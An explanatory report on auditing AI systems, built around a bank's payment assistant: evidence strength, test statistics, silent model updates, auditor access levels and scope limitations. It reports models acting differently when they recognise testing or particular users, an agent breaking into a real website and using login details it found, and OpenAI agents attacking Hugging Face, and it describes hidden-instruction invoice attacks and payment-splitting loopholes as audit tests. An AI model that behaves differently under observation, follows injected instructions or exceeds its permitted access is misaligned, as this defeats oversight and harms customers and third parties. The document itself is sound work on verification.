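PCI DSS has separate procedures for the first two stages. For one requirement, which covers firewalls and similar barriers between networks, the assessor first examines the company's written configuration standard, then checks whether the actual settings match it. A company with a good written standard but neglected firewalls would pass the first check and fail the second. Neither check involves sending traffic to the firewall to see what gets through, though PCI DSS has a separate chapter on security testing.

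Together, NIST's three methods (examine, interview and test) can cover all three stages. Auditors can test people's work as well as software, for example by triggering an alarm on a Sunday to see whether anyone at the bank responds.

Ross and Pillitteri also give each method two settings: depth, which is how rigorous the work is, and coverage, which is how much of the system it includes. Without these settings, "examined the log" could mean that an auditor read one entry or reconciled a year of them.

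PCI DSS uses slightly different methods: examine, observe and interview. Observing includes watching a person perform a task or a system respond to input, so it overlaps with NIST's testing.

For AI systems, confirming that a control is installed can be especially weak evidence that it works. Suppose the vendor's only control is a line in the system prompt telling the model never to send more than £1,000 without approval. An auditor can confirm that the control is installed by reading the line, but the model may follow it in most conversations and ignore it when an invoice contains a contrary instruction. A limit in the payment software can have bugs, but it does not depend on the model following instructions. If a safeguard is only an instruction to the model, an auditor should want much more testing before calling it verified.

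### Which evidence is strongest?

The list below ranks the kinds of evidence for the approval step roughly from weakest to strongest. Evidence ranks higher the less the auditor has to rely on what the vendor says or chooses to show.

1. *Assertion.* The vendor's website or sales team says that large payments need approval. This gives the auditor something to check but hardly any reason to believe it.
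2. *Policy document.* The signed policy sets the limit at £1,000 and names the people who may approve payments. It shows what the vendor intended, and the limit in it may differ from the one in the software.
3. *Interview.* The bank employee who approves payments explains how she does it, without the policy in front of her. She may reveal that her whole team shares one login. But people also tend to describe what should happen, especially to auditors.
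4. *Operating record.* A log lists six months of payments with the time of each approval and the name of the approver. It covers far more payments than an auditor could watch, but it may omit those that bypassed the system. The auditor can compare it with the bank's own ledger to find them.
5. *Direct observation.* The auditor watches a £1,200 payment wait in the queue until an employee releases it. This shows that the step can work, at least for an ordinary payment with an auditor in the room.
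6. *Repetition of the vendor's test.* The auditor reruns the vendor's 200 test payments on version 4.2 and gets the same results. The vendor can no longer have simply misreported them, but it still chose the payments.
7. *The auditor's own test.* The auditor tries foreign currencies, hides instructions in invoices and changes an amount after approval. The vendor controls neither the cases nor the scoring.

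Which evidence is best depends on the requirement. If a contract required someone to approve every large payment last year, an approval log that matches the bank's ledger would be better evidence than any test the auditor could run today. To find out whether staff understand their duties, the auditor has to talk to them. Under PCI DSS, assessors examine documents to see whether a company has assigned responsibilities, and interview staff to see whether they understand them.

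The ranking also applies mainly to evidence in the vendor's favour. If the vendor's chief engineer says the approval step has been broken since March, the auditor should take this seriously, even though it is only an assertion. A single log entry showing an unapproved payment can outweigh a week of successful tests, once the auditor has ruled out a logging error.

NIST advises judging an assessment by the soundness of its reasoning rather than by which methods the assessor used. This is a fair warning against treating the list as a points system, in which ten policies could add up to a test. An auditor might learn more from reading the payment code carefully than from running a sloppy test, and would also learn which tests are worth running.

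Even with strong evidence, an auditor usually has to trust the vendor to some degree. A vendor could forge its log or give the auditor a specially prepared copy of the assistant. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower assurance levels and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. A "verified" result today therefore generally assumes that the vendor has not tried hard to deceive the auditor, and auditors should state that assumption in the report.

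### Repeating the vendor's tests or designing new ones

The Frontier Model Forum treats the last two kinds of evidence as separate functions of outside assessment. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. In *robustness* work, the assessor examines the same safety claims with different methods, which may include attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. In the third function, *supplementation*, outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra staff. This can greatly improve the developer's testing, but it doesn't give a buyer an independent check.

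An auditor can confirm a claim in several ways. Suppose the vendor reports that it gave the assistant 200 invoices with hidden payment instructions, and that the assistant held every payment above £1,000. In a *replication*, the auditor runs the same invoices again. This may expose errors in the original set-up, or show that a small change of wording gives a different result. The auditor needs nearly the same version of the model and a full record of the procedure, which vendors often cannot supply. Even then, the results may vary somewhat because the model does not always respond the same way.

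In a *methodology review*, the auditor checks whether the test measures what the vendor says it measures. If all 200 invoices contain the same blunt instruction in white type, the test repeats one attack 200 times. The auditor can spot this by reading the invoices, but would need to run the test to find a fault in the scoring software.

A *holistic review* follows the vendor's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. For example, a good result on invoices does not support the claim that "large payments always need a person's approval" if customers can also forward emails to the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this review depends on documents, which describe the intended design and may not match the running system.

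If the replication succeeds, the auditor has verified that the vendor's test gives the reported result. Whether the requirement itself is verified depends on how well the test covers it. For the approval step, the auditor should probably also write new attacks, since a fraudster would not be limited to the vendor's 200 invoices.

Independent testing costs more than confirmation, and not every requirement warrants it. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capability thresholds, while those near or past them might benefit from both confirmation and independent testing. The Forum represents the developers, who would have to open their systems to the extra testing, so it has some interest in limiting demand for it. Still, matching effort to risk makes sense. The bank could accept a replication of the vendor's test for correct branch opening hours, but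 pay for new attacks on the payment tool.

### Who has to prove what?

CMMC and PCI DSS put most of the burden of proof on the company under assessment. If the company cannot show that it meets a requirement, it gets no credit for it. The practical argument is that the company built the control and holds the records, so it can usually produce the evidence much more easily than an outsider could. PCI DSS also requires service providers to give customers evidence about the requirements they handle on the customers' behalf. The bank could put a similar duty in its contract with the vendor, but the vendor might struggle to get the same promise from a much larger upstream developer.

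When different gaps have separate labels, the auditor shares the burden of proof. The vendor still has to supply, or let the auditor collect, enough evidence for "verified". But "not met" is the auditor's own claim, so it needs a record of the payment that got through, with the time and the version. For "absent", the auditor should be able to say whom they asked and where they looked. "Not applicable" needs evidence too, because otherwise a vendor could avoid awkward requirements by saying that they concern somebody else.

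A good argument against separating "unverified" from "not met" is that, if "unverified" sounds milder, a vendor whose approval step fails its internal tests is better off withholding the results than handing them over. CMMC and PCI DSS avoid rewarding this by giving a company that withholds its evidence the same label as one that fails.

The bank can remove most of the vendor's incentive to withhold evidence without merging the labels. Its contract could bar the assistant from making payments above £1,000 until the requirement is verified. "Unverified" and "not met" would then have the same consequence for the vendor, and the bank would still know which problem it had. Readers outside the contract may still count only the "not met" results and conclude that a report with none looks good, so the auditor should say why evidence is missing, especially if the vendor refused to provide it.

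### How two auditors can disagree on one requirement

Two auditors could receive the same evidence about the approval step: the policy, the correct settings, 40 test payments that all waited for approval, and a six-month log with nine days missing after a storage fault. One might mark the requirement verified because the step plainly works, while the other might mark it unverified because the requirement covers every payment and nobody can account for any payments on the missing days.

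Both auditors have the facts right but disagree about whether the requirement covers what the assistant does now or everything it has done since the bank switched it on. The evidence standard should have settled this before the audit. If it required a complete six-month log, the second auditor is right.

Auditors might also read the requirement differently. Suppose a tester asks the assistant to send £1,800 as two payments of £900, and it sends both without approval. Neither payment is above £1,000, so the requirement is literally met. An auditor who considers its purpose might still call this a failure, since the bank wanted a person to look at large transfers. It is probably better to follow the literal wording, describe the loophole prominently and suggest a new requirement for split payments. Otherwise the vendor can fairly complain that the auditor changed the rule after seeing the result.

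ISO's grades leave room for a similar dispute. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can indicate a systemic failure and so count as a major one. If staff skipped the approval step three times in three months, one auditor may treat these as separate lapses and another as a systemic failure. The grade can affect certification. In one certification body's scheme that European Accreditation discusses, the company must resolve a major nonconformity before the body decides on a certificate, but needs only an acceptable plan for a minor one.

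Readers can work through disagreements about a requirement's status only if the report gives the evidence and reasoning behind it. CMMC requires some of this, since assessors must document why the evidence falls short for each objective they mark "not met". It would be useful to explain "verified" in the same way, because auditors are more likely to give that status without an explanation.

The vendor should see the reasoning too. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. If the vendor finds the nine missing days in a backup, that is new evidence, and the second auditor may well change the result to verified. The result should stay unverified if the vendor only argues that nine days are too few to matter, because that is a request for a lower standard.

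## How much testing does a verified status need, and how long does it last?

Suppose the auditor sends 40 test payments above £1,000 through the bank's assistant, and all 40 wait for approval. An approval step that let through 7 in every 100 such payments would still pass this test about one time in twenty. If the bank can tolerate at most one failure in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 test payments without a failure, and even those may show little if they are all alike.

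### What a clean run shows

If the approval step fails at a rate p, it holds each payment with a probability of 1 − p. As long as the results are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more or less likely, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants to know how high p could be before a clean run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, so the auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and gets:

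p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim of "below 1%", and about 3,000 support "below 0.1%".

The chance that a test catches at least one failure follows from the same reasoning. It is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Independent trials | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
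|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 33% | 4% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A test of 300 payments would almost certainly expose an approval step that fails 1% of the time, but about three times out of four it would miss one that fails 0.1% of the time. If the bank's customers make 10,000 large payments a month, a 0.1% failure rate means ten unapproved payments a month.

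The 95% describes how the test performs, not the probability that the assistant meets the requirement, which also depends on how likely a fault was before testing.

Public safety tests are mostly too small to detect rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.57%. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts still has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench with no failures. Kaur doesn't dismiss these tests, because most are large enough to check for failure rates around 1%. But the same clean run is not enough to support a vendor's claim about rare disasters.

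When the bank sets the number of trials, it should allow for a failure. With one failure, it takes about 473 trials rather than 299 to support "below 1%". The formula applies only if the number of trials is set in advance, so it doesn't cover an auditor who sees a failure at trial 250 and keeps testing until the numbers look good.

Testing alone is impractical for very low failure rates. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). The paper proposes analysing the code to prove that the program behaves correctly on most inputs, then testing only the rest. If the analysis settles 90% of cases, the auditor needs a tenth as many tests. This could work for a £1,000 limit in ordinary payment software, but nobody can yet analyse a language model's response to an invoice in this way. This is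 another reason to put the limit in the software and not just in the model's instructions.

### When 300 tests are worth fewer

The formulas assume that trials are independent, but test prompts are often variations of one another. An auditor who writes 12 attacks and words each one in 25 ways has 300 prompts, but if the assistant resists one wording of an attack, it will probably resist most of the others.

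Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely results within a family are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Even with ρ at 0.1, the design effect for those 300 prompts is 3.4, so they count as about 88 and support only a claim of "below 3.4%". In the worst case, if all 300 succeed or fail together, they count as one trial. Kaur warns that this correction is an approximation and recommends also reporting a bound from a statistical model that accounts for the families directly.

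The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty.

Running one prompt many times doesn't count as testing many independent prompts either, but it is still worth doing because the replies vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and treated the majority result as correct. A single run disagreed with that majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs reduced this to about 5%. A majority would be the wrong standard for the bank's approval step, where the auditor should count a prompt as a failure even if the assistant sends the money in only one run out of five.

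Reports often leave out what the auditor counted. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give how many were worse than the refusal. A reader can estimate how many prompts can produce a worse response, but not how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

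### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n rule covers only inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. The bank therefore learns little about fraudsters from a failure rate of 0.1% on randomly chosen invoices, because a fraudster can try invoices until one works and then send it to a thousand customers.

Skilled testers learn from each attempt, as the fraudster would, so their attempts aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. The 40 hours of attacks in the bank's requirement would be one trial, and a second would need different testers who share no notes with the first team.

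One trial can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling unsafe systems from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth. If the campaign broke 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, a failure would reduce the odds by only a third. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high success rate alone how well a campaign separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones.

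To estimate the first of these rates, the vendor could prepare a copy of the assistant with a known hole in its defences, and the auditor could count how many separate teams find it within 40 hours. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build reference models like this but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The estimate will overstate the teams' ability if the planted hole is easier to find than a real one.

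More elaborate statistics still need such assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a limited number of attempts. According to the paper, these bounds rest on assumptions that audits do not test, and changing the assumptions can change the results substantially. An auditor who uses such a bound should print its assumptions next to it.

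### Does the test match the claim?

A large, well-designed test can still measure the wrong property. Among the suites Kaur reviewed, XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions about safety. A vendor's assistant could do well on both and still send money to fraudsters.

Scoring matters as much as the prompts. If the auditor uses another AI model to score the replies and it misses half of the failures, finding no failures in 300 replies supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 2%. Auditors can estimate the miss rate by mixing in some replies they already know are bad.

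Test inputs need to resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Results can also depend heavily on wording. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models admit to being AI when asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%.

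A score on a fixed set of questions also measures less than many readers assume. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, separates accuracy on the benchmark itself from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually care about the second figure, which is less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions.

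Finally, the auditor has to test the configuration that the bank runs, including the sampling settings. Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its replies vary. A lower temperature makes results easier to reproduce, but it can change the behaviour under test. The model version can also change during testing, which *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists as one reason why repeated samples may not be independent. The auditor should record the version with every result.

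### Models that respond to who is asking

Even the right configuration may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The auditor's identity may also matter.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues), published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, measured how models respond to different users who ask for the same thing. It used 280 invented or real user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans as a baseline. The model saw each identity through an email address and a short note in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It then did four tasks, with about 100 items for each set-up: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating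 its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and handling borderline harmful requests.

The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. It also more often reasoned before answering, but outright refusals hardly changed. Some individuals produced much larger shifts. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its predictions about itself fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results are not evidence about the people named.

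The team then compared Askell's identity with four controls on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs of recognition would therefore probably miss the effect in most recent models.

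The study gives auditors a reason to check for the effect, but it doesn't show that audits are generally wrong. The researchers expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a model had cheated, tended to show none. The researchers mostly measured models' responses to fixed prompts rather than their performance in critical work. They didn't test auditors as a group. However, the invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction as the famous names, so an audit firm's email address could plausibly have some effect.

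The bank's auditor can borrow the study's design and send the same requests from two equal groups of test accounts, one that looks like ordinary customers and one that carries the audit firm's name. If the results differ, those from the ordinary-looking accounts are the better guide to what customers will get.

### Should auditors sample real use?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors cannot rely on test environments alone. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes him as saying that auditors must find a way to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, is not convinced by sampling random interactions for people to review, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

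Both have a point, because they want to find different failures. A random sample of the bank's real payments is the best way to estimate how often the approval step fails in normal use. It removes doubt about whether the test inputs are realistic, and the 3/n rule applies to it fairly directly. But if one conversation in 100,000 contains a new kind of fraud, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including an example. Somebody has to invent that fraud and try it to find the failure before customers lose money.

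Sampling real use also requires access to private conversations, and it can begin only after launch, which is late for a requirement about serious harm. For the approval step, the auditor could run staged attacks before launch and sample real payments afterwards. The staged attacks would still face the problem Transluce found. Steinhardt told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

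### Is the tested model still running?

A verified result describes the system on the day of the test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts later changes by where they occur. A provider can retrain or compress the model. It can change the system around the model, such as the routing that decides which model answers. It can also make its chatbot behave differently from the API, which other companies' software connects to.

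Model names often cause confusion because some are *aliases*, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time, while a *snapshot* name refers to one fixed version. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024, but the name has referred to several different models. If the bank's vendor uses an alias, the assistant can change overnight without the vendor changing anything.

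Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or other versioned names, and five documented a way to fix the version, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents. One person scored the companies from public information and a co-author checked the evidence, so some individual scores are disputable. The finding that no company published enough is more reliable, because they searched specifically for counterexamples. An auditor with private access might be able to confirm that the models match.

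Outsiders can also compare a model's replies with those of a trusted copy, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) does. It treats a hosted model as liable to vary from one period to the next, because the host can switch machines, numerical precision or routing. Passing a check on Monday therefore doesn't show that the model would pass on Thursday. The method can detect a difference, but the replies alone can't prove which part changed or whether the change was deliberate. It also doesn't check tools, so the bank would need a separate test for payments.

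The vendor can make this easier by using a model snapshot, recording the snapshot's name with every reply, and keeping a dated copy of each prompt and filter setting. An auditor can then compare two sets of files in minutes. This comparison covers everything the vendor controls, but it relies on the upstream developer's label to identify the model.

### Which changes matter?

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful, but ignoring changes would make old results misleading, so auditors need to judge which changes are *material*, meaning large enough to put a result in doubt. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks often use words like "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining them. They propose three kinds of trigger: new capabilities, drift in behaviour, and changed components. At the bank, these might be the assistant gaining the ability to set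 up standing orders, a shift in how often it refuses requests, and a new payment filter.

To measure drift, the auditor can run the same requests on the old and new versions and count how often the outcome changes. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that version t and version t + 1 produce different outcomes for the same request. The outcome might be to answer, decline, pass the request to a person or authorise an action. If 10 of 500 requests have a different outcome, the estimated drift is 2%. The auditor should also run the old version twice, because some outcomes will differ by chance.

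The auditor can use the drift figure to identify which requests to inspect, though some of the changes may be improvements. The figure reflects only the type of outcome, so if both versions authorise a payment but the new one sends it to the wrong account, the measured drift is zero. *RADE* recommends also scoring correctness and adding fresh requests to the fixed set. Fresh requests also matter after a repair, because the vendor may have fixed only the examples that failed.

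Existing logs can reduce retesting. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded tasks under a proposed new rule to see where the rule would have changed what happened. Suppose the bank wants to lower its approval limit from £1,000 to £500. Payments below £500 would go through as before, so the log already covers them. Payments between £500 and £1,000 would now stop for approval, but the log cannot show what the assistant would do next. It might wait, or it might split the payment in two.

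The researchers tested the method on an agent working in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A log of 7,200 tasks wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two new rules that let the agent try again after a refusal. They then reran only the tasks that each rule would have blocked, starting from saved copies of the sandbox. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests, and used half as many calls to the agent as a live test whose size was set afterwards for comparison. The method assumes that nothing else has changed, so an unannounced model update under the same name would make its results unreliable. The vendor also has to save the right records before anyone knows which change is coming.

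### Certification that lapses automatically

Brundage and colleagues want the frequency of checks to match how quickly things change. Their scheme could work at the bank as follows:

| What can change | Example at the bank | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving organisation | Who responds to alarms, and how | Once or twice a year |
| Occasional events | A new model, a new tool or a serious incident | After each event |
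| Fast-moving behaviour and settings | Filter thresholds, refusal rates, how customers use the assistant | Continuously, with automatic alerts |

They would also have each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of those conditions changed materially, the certification would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it. Buyers wouldn't have to guess whether a year-old report still described the product.

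If a person needs two minutes to check each reply, 3,000 trials take 100 hours, and a vendor that updates its filters every week would have to repeat that work every week. The vendor might delay a security fix to keep its certification, which would leave customers less safe. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, lists cost, administrative burden and the pace of change among the barriers to monitoring AI in use. It found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and treats how often to monitor as an open question.

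Automatic expiry also needs a trigger, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on one. If every change suspends a result, buyers will soon learn to ignore suspensions. If the vendor decides which changes are material, it has an incentive to decide that very few are. Automatic expiry also can't respond to an upstream update that nobody announces.

The bank can write triggers into its contract without waiting for a consensus. A new model snapshot, payment tool or filter could suspend the results that depend on it, and a short automated test could run every night to catch changes that nobody reported. The bank could then keep the full 3,000 trials for new models and for nightly results that look wrong. Each result should also have an expiry date, perhaps a year away, even if the assistant never changes, because fraudsters will have learned new tricks by then.

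## What must the auditor be allowed to see?

An auditor could run the 3,000 test payments with a few customer accounts and a copy of the payment log. But if the bank's contract also requires the vendor to delete customers' chats after 90 days, the auditor can't check that by using the assistant. The auditor has to look at the vendor's storage and probably talk to the person who runs it.

### Four kinds of access

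With *black-box* access, the auditor can send inputs to a model or system and see the outputs, as a customer can. With *gray-box* access, the auditor also sees part of what happens in between, such as the model's written reasoning or the score that a filter gives each message. With *white-box* access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and often alter it. *Non-technical* access covers records, such as incident reports and meeting notes, and the staff who can explain them.

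| Access | A requirement it can settle | A requirement it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The assistant refuses no more than 2 in every 100 ordinary banking requests | The vendor deletes chats after 90 days |
| Gray-box | The filter stops invoices with hidden instructions before the model reads them | The upstream developer never trained its model on the bank's chats |
| White-box | The model has exactly the same weights as the version its developer assessed | Someone responds to alarms at weekends |
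| Records and staff | Two named people approve every change to the payment limit | The assistant resists instructions hidden in invoices |

A partial view of the system, such as access to the filter's log, helps the auditor check the filter requirement. If the auditor uploads a doctored invoice and no money moves, the filter may have caught the invoice, or the model may have happened to ignore the instruction in it. A customer couldn't tell which happened, but the auditor can find out from the log. The bank needs to know because the upstream developer could replace the model next month.

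White-box access also lets an auditor retrain a model to see how dangerous it could become if its safeguards failed. Even with this access, the auditor can't be certain how the model will behave. The bank's vendor rents its model, so it has no weights to show an auditor.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. For their lowest level of audit, which they otherwise describe as black-box, Brundage and colleagues include access to the model's written reasoning and the probabilities behind its choice of words. A contract that promises only "gray-box access" will probably lead to an argument, so the bank should list the logs and settings its auditor may see.

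Records are useful only if the auditor can find the right ones. Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that having a million documents is no more useful to an auditor than having none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer could, for example, point to the one settings file that matters or mention that somebody switched off the deletion job in June, though the auditor would still have to check the file.

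Testing a finished model from outside also misses what happened before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation and would like more access, but its point is hard to dispute. A developer may use a model internally for months before customers see it, and only the developer's records and staff can show what it did in that time.

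### The four AI Assurance Levels

In the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, each level adds to the access of the one below.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
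| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; incident records; interviews across departments | Negligence; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any record or process; all relevant staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
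| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty", and they assume in their dates for the top two levels that significant investment begins soon. Auditing one banking assistant from a small vendor should cost much less than auditing a frontier developer, but the $300,000 figure helps explain why a small bank might settle for a week of testing.

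Accountants give two degrees of assurance. An ordinary annual audit gives *reasonable* assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. A lighter review gives *limited* assurance, and the accountant reports only having found nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong. AAL-1 resembles the review in name and wording. In its sample conclusion, the auditors "found no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The AAL-2 sample conclusion is positive because the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. But they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

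AAL-3, where the conclusion is "highly likely to be true", is probably the nearest equivalent of the accountants' reasonable assurance, though Brundage and colleagues don't match their levels to the accountants' terms one by one. AAL-4 has no counterpart in accounting and draws on the verification of arms-control treaties. So a buyer who expects something like an audit of a company's annual accounts will expect too much of an AAL-1 report, which some other fields wouldn't count as an audit.

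It is unclear whether any finished audit has reached AAL-2. The most likely candidate is METR's work at Anthropic, where a team from the independent evaluator began to receive the same sort of access as employees in the autumn of 2026. That is probably enough access, but AAL-2 also requires auditors to spend months gathering direct evidence, to verify most or all of the company's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe), and to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

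### When the vendor refuses access

Financial auditors call a gap in the evidence they can obtain a *scope limitation*. ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, has detailed rules for it. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, covers similar ground in AS 3105.

Suppose a client won't show its auditor the records of one subsidiary. Under ISA 705, the auditor asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there isn't one, and the possible errors are material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which says that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the missing evidence. If the possible errors could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor withdraws if that is practicable, and otherwise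 issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, declining to give any opinion. AS 3105 states more directly that the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client's restrictions significantly limit the audit.

Neither outcome is an *adverse opinion*, which states that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong. The auditor needs evidence of the errors to issue one.

In a requirement-by-requirement report, most refusals don't require a special opinion. If the bank's vendor won't show its filter log, the auditor tries alternatives, such as watching the vendor run agreed searches. If those fail, the auditor marks the filter requirement "unverified", records the refusal, and leaves the other results unchanged. But if the vendor refuses to provide the logs, the system prompt and a test account, the auditor has nothing to assess. The report then needs a disclaimer at the top, because a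 reader could mistake a page of "unverified" results for a completed audit with minor gaps.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and make *adverse inferences* where a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. The term comes from the courts, where a judge may assume that a party withheld a document because it was damaging. Brundage and colleagues cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as established practice, but both standards are more cautious. A refusal can lead to a qualification, a disclaimer or a resignation, and under ISA 705 it may also raise the auditor's estimate of the risk of fraud, but it doesn't entitle the auditor to report that the accounts are false.

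The cautious version works better for AI audits too, because a refusal isn't evidence that the filter fails. But an auditor could reasonably treat the refusal as a warning and spend more of the remaining time attacking the filter from outside.

The reason for the gap also matters. If the vendor cannot produce the upstream developer's training records because it never had them, the requirement is still unverified, but the auditor has learned nothing about the vendor's honesty and should request the records from someone else.

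### Security and trade secrets

Vendors have legitimate reasons to withhold some information from auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. They add that privacy law can restrict access to data and that export controls can keep some information from foreign nationals. An auditor with several clients could also pass one developer's methods to another, even by accident.

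Outside testers can cause harm too. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran an exercise in which OpenAI's models, without internet access, were supposed to break into a simulated target. OpenAI reports that a mistake in the set-up connected them to the internet, and that the target shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site and used login details it found there. This is a good argument for strict rules about where outsiders run tests, but a weaker one for keeping outsiders away, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

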